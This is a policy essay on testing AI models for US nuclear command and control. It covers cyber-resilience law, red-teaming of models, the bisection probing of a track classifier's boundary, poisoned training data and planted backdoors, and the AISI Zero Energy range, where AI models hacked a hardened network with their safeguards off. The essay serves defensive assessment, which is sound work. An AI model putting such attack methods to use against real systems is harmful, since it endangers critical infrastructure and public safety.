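A federal law, 10 U.S.C. § 499, requires the heads of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command to assess together, at least once a year, how well the nuclear command system would withstand cyberattacks. They must judge whether it could "operate through" a cyberattack by Russia, China or any other country or group they identify as a threat. The requirement ends on 31 December 2032.

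Operating through an attack is a demanding standard because the system must keep working even if some intruders get in. If NC3 included a machine learning model, commanders would need to know whether officers could withdraw it during a crisis and still do their jobs.

The results are classified, but the first assessment evidently worried Congress. Breaking Defense (2020) asked several people who knew about the concerns, and all declined to talk. Congress then gave the Pentagon until October 2021 to produce a plan for acting on the findings and set out who defends which parts of the system. It later added a team of senior officers to design a defence based on zero trust, close monitoring of devices and network traffic, and quick repairs. The team's mandate runs until October 2028 unless the Pentagon extends it.

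Outsiders cannot tell how much of this worked. In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began auditing what the department has done to reduce cyber risks in its high-risk NC3 systems (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2026). No findings are known.

The law's definitions also don't fit machine learning models well. An "intrusion" is an unauthorised, malicious incident that compromises an NC3 system by breaking its security or putting it into an insecure state. Suppose a contractor's employee deliberately mislabelled training data three years before the model entered service. There was no break-in, and when the model later missed a test launch, engineers might record an ordinary error. The law's other category, an "anomaly", includes suspicious or abnormal incidents and could cover this case, but only if somebody suspects that the error was deliberate.

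### Attacking a model instead of a network

A red team attacking a network usually has a clear goal, such as taking over an administrator's account. The attack either succeeds or fails, and after a success the team can show engineers the route it took so they can close it. A team attacking a model first has to agree with the model's owners on what counts as a wrong answer. An attack may work three times in ten, so the team has to repeat it and report a rate. There is often no single fault to repair. Engineers can retrain the model on the successful attacks, but slightly different attacks may still work, and the retraining may change unrelated answers.

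The result of an attack test also depends on how much access the testers have to the model. Testers who have the weights can calculate which change to an input would do the most damage, while those without them have to search for it by trial and error.

Suppose testers can only feed invented tracks to the track classifier from the earlier sections and see whether it reports a missile. At an altitude of 30 km, it reports an object moving at 2,000 m/s but not one moving at 1,000 m/s. The testers try the midpoint, keep the half of the range in which the result changes, and repeat. After ten tries, they have found the speed at which the result changes, 1,625 m/s, to within 1 m/s. Ten more tries at a different altitude give them a second point. Because this classifier's boundary is a straight line on a graph of speed against altitude, these 20 tries are enough to predict closely which objects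 it will report.

A real neural network's decision boundary is complicated, so mapping it without the weights takes many tries. But an attacker might have stolen a copy of the network, so testers should have the weights too. If an attack fails without the weights, that is weak evidence that an attacker who has them would also fail.

A thorough team would test the people and the training process too. It could slip mislabelled records into a copy of the training archive to see whether the filters catch them. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing models with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, since exhausted officers may be misled by model errors they would correct when rested.

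The Pentagon has some experience with attack testing. DARPA, its research agency, ran the GARD programme, which produced free tools for attacking and defending models. In 2025 DARPA announced another programme, SABER, to build a red team for AI in battlefield systems. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, organised a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and analysts tested chatbots for military medicine and reported over 800 possible problems. None of these programmes has published a test of a model in nuclear command.

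### Why an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness. An unsuccessful one may mean only that the testers were not good enough or ran out of time. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw, and d the probability that the team would find such a flaw if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the probability that there is a flaw is still:

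π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Suppose π, the probability of a flaw before testing, is 50%. If a team with a 40% chance of detecting such a flaw finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 38%, whereas it falls to about 9% if the team had a 90% chance. The report of a clean test would look the same in both cases.

Programme offices can estimate d by planting known flaws and counting how many the team finds. For a model, they could put backdoors in several copies and mix them with clean ones. A team that identified eight of ten backdoored copies would deserve some trust, but only for backdoors of that type. Even the most skilled team would miss the undetectable kind described in the section on poisoned data.

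The estimate also goes out of date. If attackers improve after the test, they may easily find a flaw that nobody could find a year earlier.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to test how well AI models can hack. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt, while two newer ones succeeded in every run they completed. Anyone who had relied on the older model's results would have thought the network much safer than it was.

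Unlike earlier AISI cyber ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak route for the models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the computers. The models started from one machine with a network connection but no passwords. AISI asked them only to recover the information that would give them administrative control of the research area. The models worked out how the protocols and operating systems behaved, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own hacking tools.

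Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78% on this network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April.

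The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- No human or AI defenders were watching the network or responding to alarms.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.
- The computers lacked a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and their software patches dated from before September 2026.

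These conditions matter to different degrees for a nuclear command system. The lack of safeguards on the models is a minor limitation, because a hostile state could use its own model without any. The lack of defenders is a much bigger one, because fifteen hours of experiments might well attract attention on a closely watched network, although the operators in GAO's 2018 report had grown used to ignoring their alarm. Because of the router mistake, the test does not establish whether the models could have got in from outside.

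Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an AISI simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts (Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

### Old code and isolated systems

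Age protects some nuclear systems better than others. A warhead with hardly any software gives a hacker little to attack, however good AI becomes. An old command program that few people understand is more exposed, because much of its protection comes from the work an attacker must do to learn how it functions. That work used to take skilled people, and states had a limited number of them. Models did similar work on Zero Energy in hours, for the price of a cheap flight.

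Nobody has published a comparable test on old military software. Zero Energy ran on Windows, which has a vast public literature, and a model would find an undocumented 1970s system harder. The model would also need a copy of the code or a connection to a computer running it, so keeping the code secret is still useful. Once somebody has obtained a copy, however, relying on the code's unfamiliarity to protect it looks much less safe than it did a year ago.

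The test does not show whether AI can cross an air gap, since the models began with a connection. But specialists spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and its boundary still had an unintended hole. Military networks can have such holes too, so testers should start some attacks from inside an isolated network to find out how far an intruder could get after the isolation fails.

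Real attacks are becoming more frequent, although they are less impressive than the tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in late November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of them using familiar weaknesses. Such attacks exploit poor passwords and unencrypted links of the kind GAO described in 2018.

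### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can use these models too, and they have an important advantage over most attackers because they own the source code. A programme office could copy an old command program to a separate classified network, have a model search it for flaws for months, and then repair the original. Models can also write proofs that a repaired program has no memory errors, as described in the aviation section. Large software makers are already finding flaws this way. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that some now fix hundreds in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

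After a flaw is found, it still has to be repaired. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can try something and see what breaks, but the owner of a nuclear system has to test each repair and often certify it again. If a model finds 200 flaws in a week and certifiers take nine months to approve the repairs, the office will have to keep the list of flaws secret for those nine months, though it would still be better off than if only an enemy had the list.

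### Fail-safe reviews

Even with better testing, states must still decide who should approve a model for service. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These periodic, independent reviews examine nuclear and related systems and aim to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

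The best argument for these reviews is their breadth. The Air Force's software manual covers the weapon system, and an authorization to operate covers one system on one network. A fail-safe review could follow a false report from a commercial language model through an intelligence summary to the officer who briefs the President. Its members could also ask where AI is already in use, a question that cannot be answered from public sources even for the United States. A government can also review its own forces without a treaty and without sharing its secrets.

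The reviewers would need access to some of the country's most secret systems and an understanding of both nuclear operations and modern AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

Timing is a more serious objection. If a review takes a year and happens every five years, engineers may replace the model several times between reviews. A review panel could deal with this by examining the rules for approving and replacing models instead of one set of weights. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes independent audits and regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations. These would help fill the gap between reviews. But reviewers and auditors usually only advise, so someone else has to be willing to keep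 a model out of service.

### A joint risk framework

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes checking models before they enter service. STRATCOM, DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write a common guide to assessing AI in nuclear systems. It would cover false statements that a model makes with confidence, how people work with the model, and its security against known attacks. STRATCOM and the CDAO would then carry out the assessments. DARPA and the CDAO would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials coordinate work on the arsenal.

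A common guide would fill a gap, since Congress has declared that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards but has not set a test for whether it does. It would also let officials match the effort to the danger. For example, a model used to study how warheads age could go through a lighter process than one used to help officers interpret a missile warning.

Realistic tests would be expensive because they need secret sensor data, serving officers and a classified site. The weakest part of the plan is the CDAO's role. The CDAO is also responsible for meeting the 30-day target for fielding models, so it is badly placed to decide that one is not ready. The proposal would be stronger if an independent body could block a model's use in nuclear command and control, but the test office, which might have been the obvious candidate, has lost most of its civilian posts.

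### Keeping machine learning out

Some functions may be too dangerous to give to any model, however well it does in tests. There is wide agreement that automatic launch, the most extreme case, is one of them. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that states should avoid using AI to launch a retaliatory strike automatically, and calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand the launch decision to a machine anyway, and that the danger is that AI will make people more likely to choose war, for instance through miscalculation. If that is right, a ban on automatic launch would have few drawbacks but would leave most of the danger in place.

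Whether to exclude models from warning and assessment is a harder question. The argument for excluding them is that the tests are weak and a single missed fault could kill millions of people. Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than nuclear operations. He considers exercises and wargames essential but not sufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. Excluding models also removes the need to monitor them, retrain them and maintain a second supplier.

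The main objection is that refusing new tools is also dangerous. Hypersonic gliders, crowded orbits and a growing volume of sensor data make analysts' work harder, and older software may miss an attack or recognise it too late. Attackers will use AI against military networks whether or not the defenders do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) takes a middle position. It identifies possible gains for nuclear surety, planning and predictive maintenance, but argues that human judgement must remain in critical decisions.

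The objection is weaker for network defence. Most of the benefit comes from finding and repairing flaws, and engineers can do that with a model on a separate network, then install ordinary, reviewed code without making the model part of the command system. Watching live traffic for intruders does require a model in the system. It would be reasonable to let that model alert a person but not disconnect anything, because an attacker who could trigger an automatic disconnection could easily block a valid order.

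The objection is stronger for missile warning, where preparation cannot replace recognising a real launch sooner. But it depends on the model being faster or more accurate, and no public test has measured this for a nuclear warning system. The Pentagon could test it by giving some officers the model and others only the existing software, then running both groups through the same recorded launches and simulated attacks. Some cases should include a model that a red team has manipulated. If the officers with the model gained only a few seconds and were fooled more often, the case for keeping it out of warning would be strong. If they gained several minutes and still caught the manipulated cases, there would be a good argument for adding it as one more source alongside the existing sensors and software.
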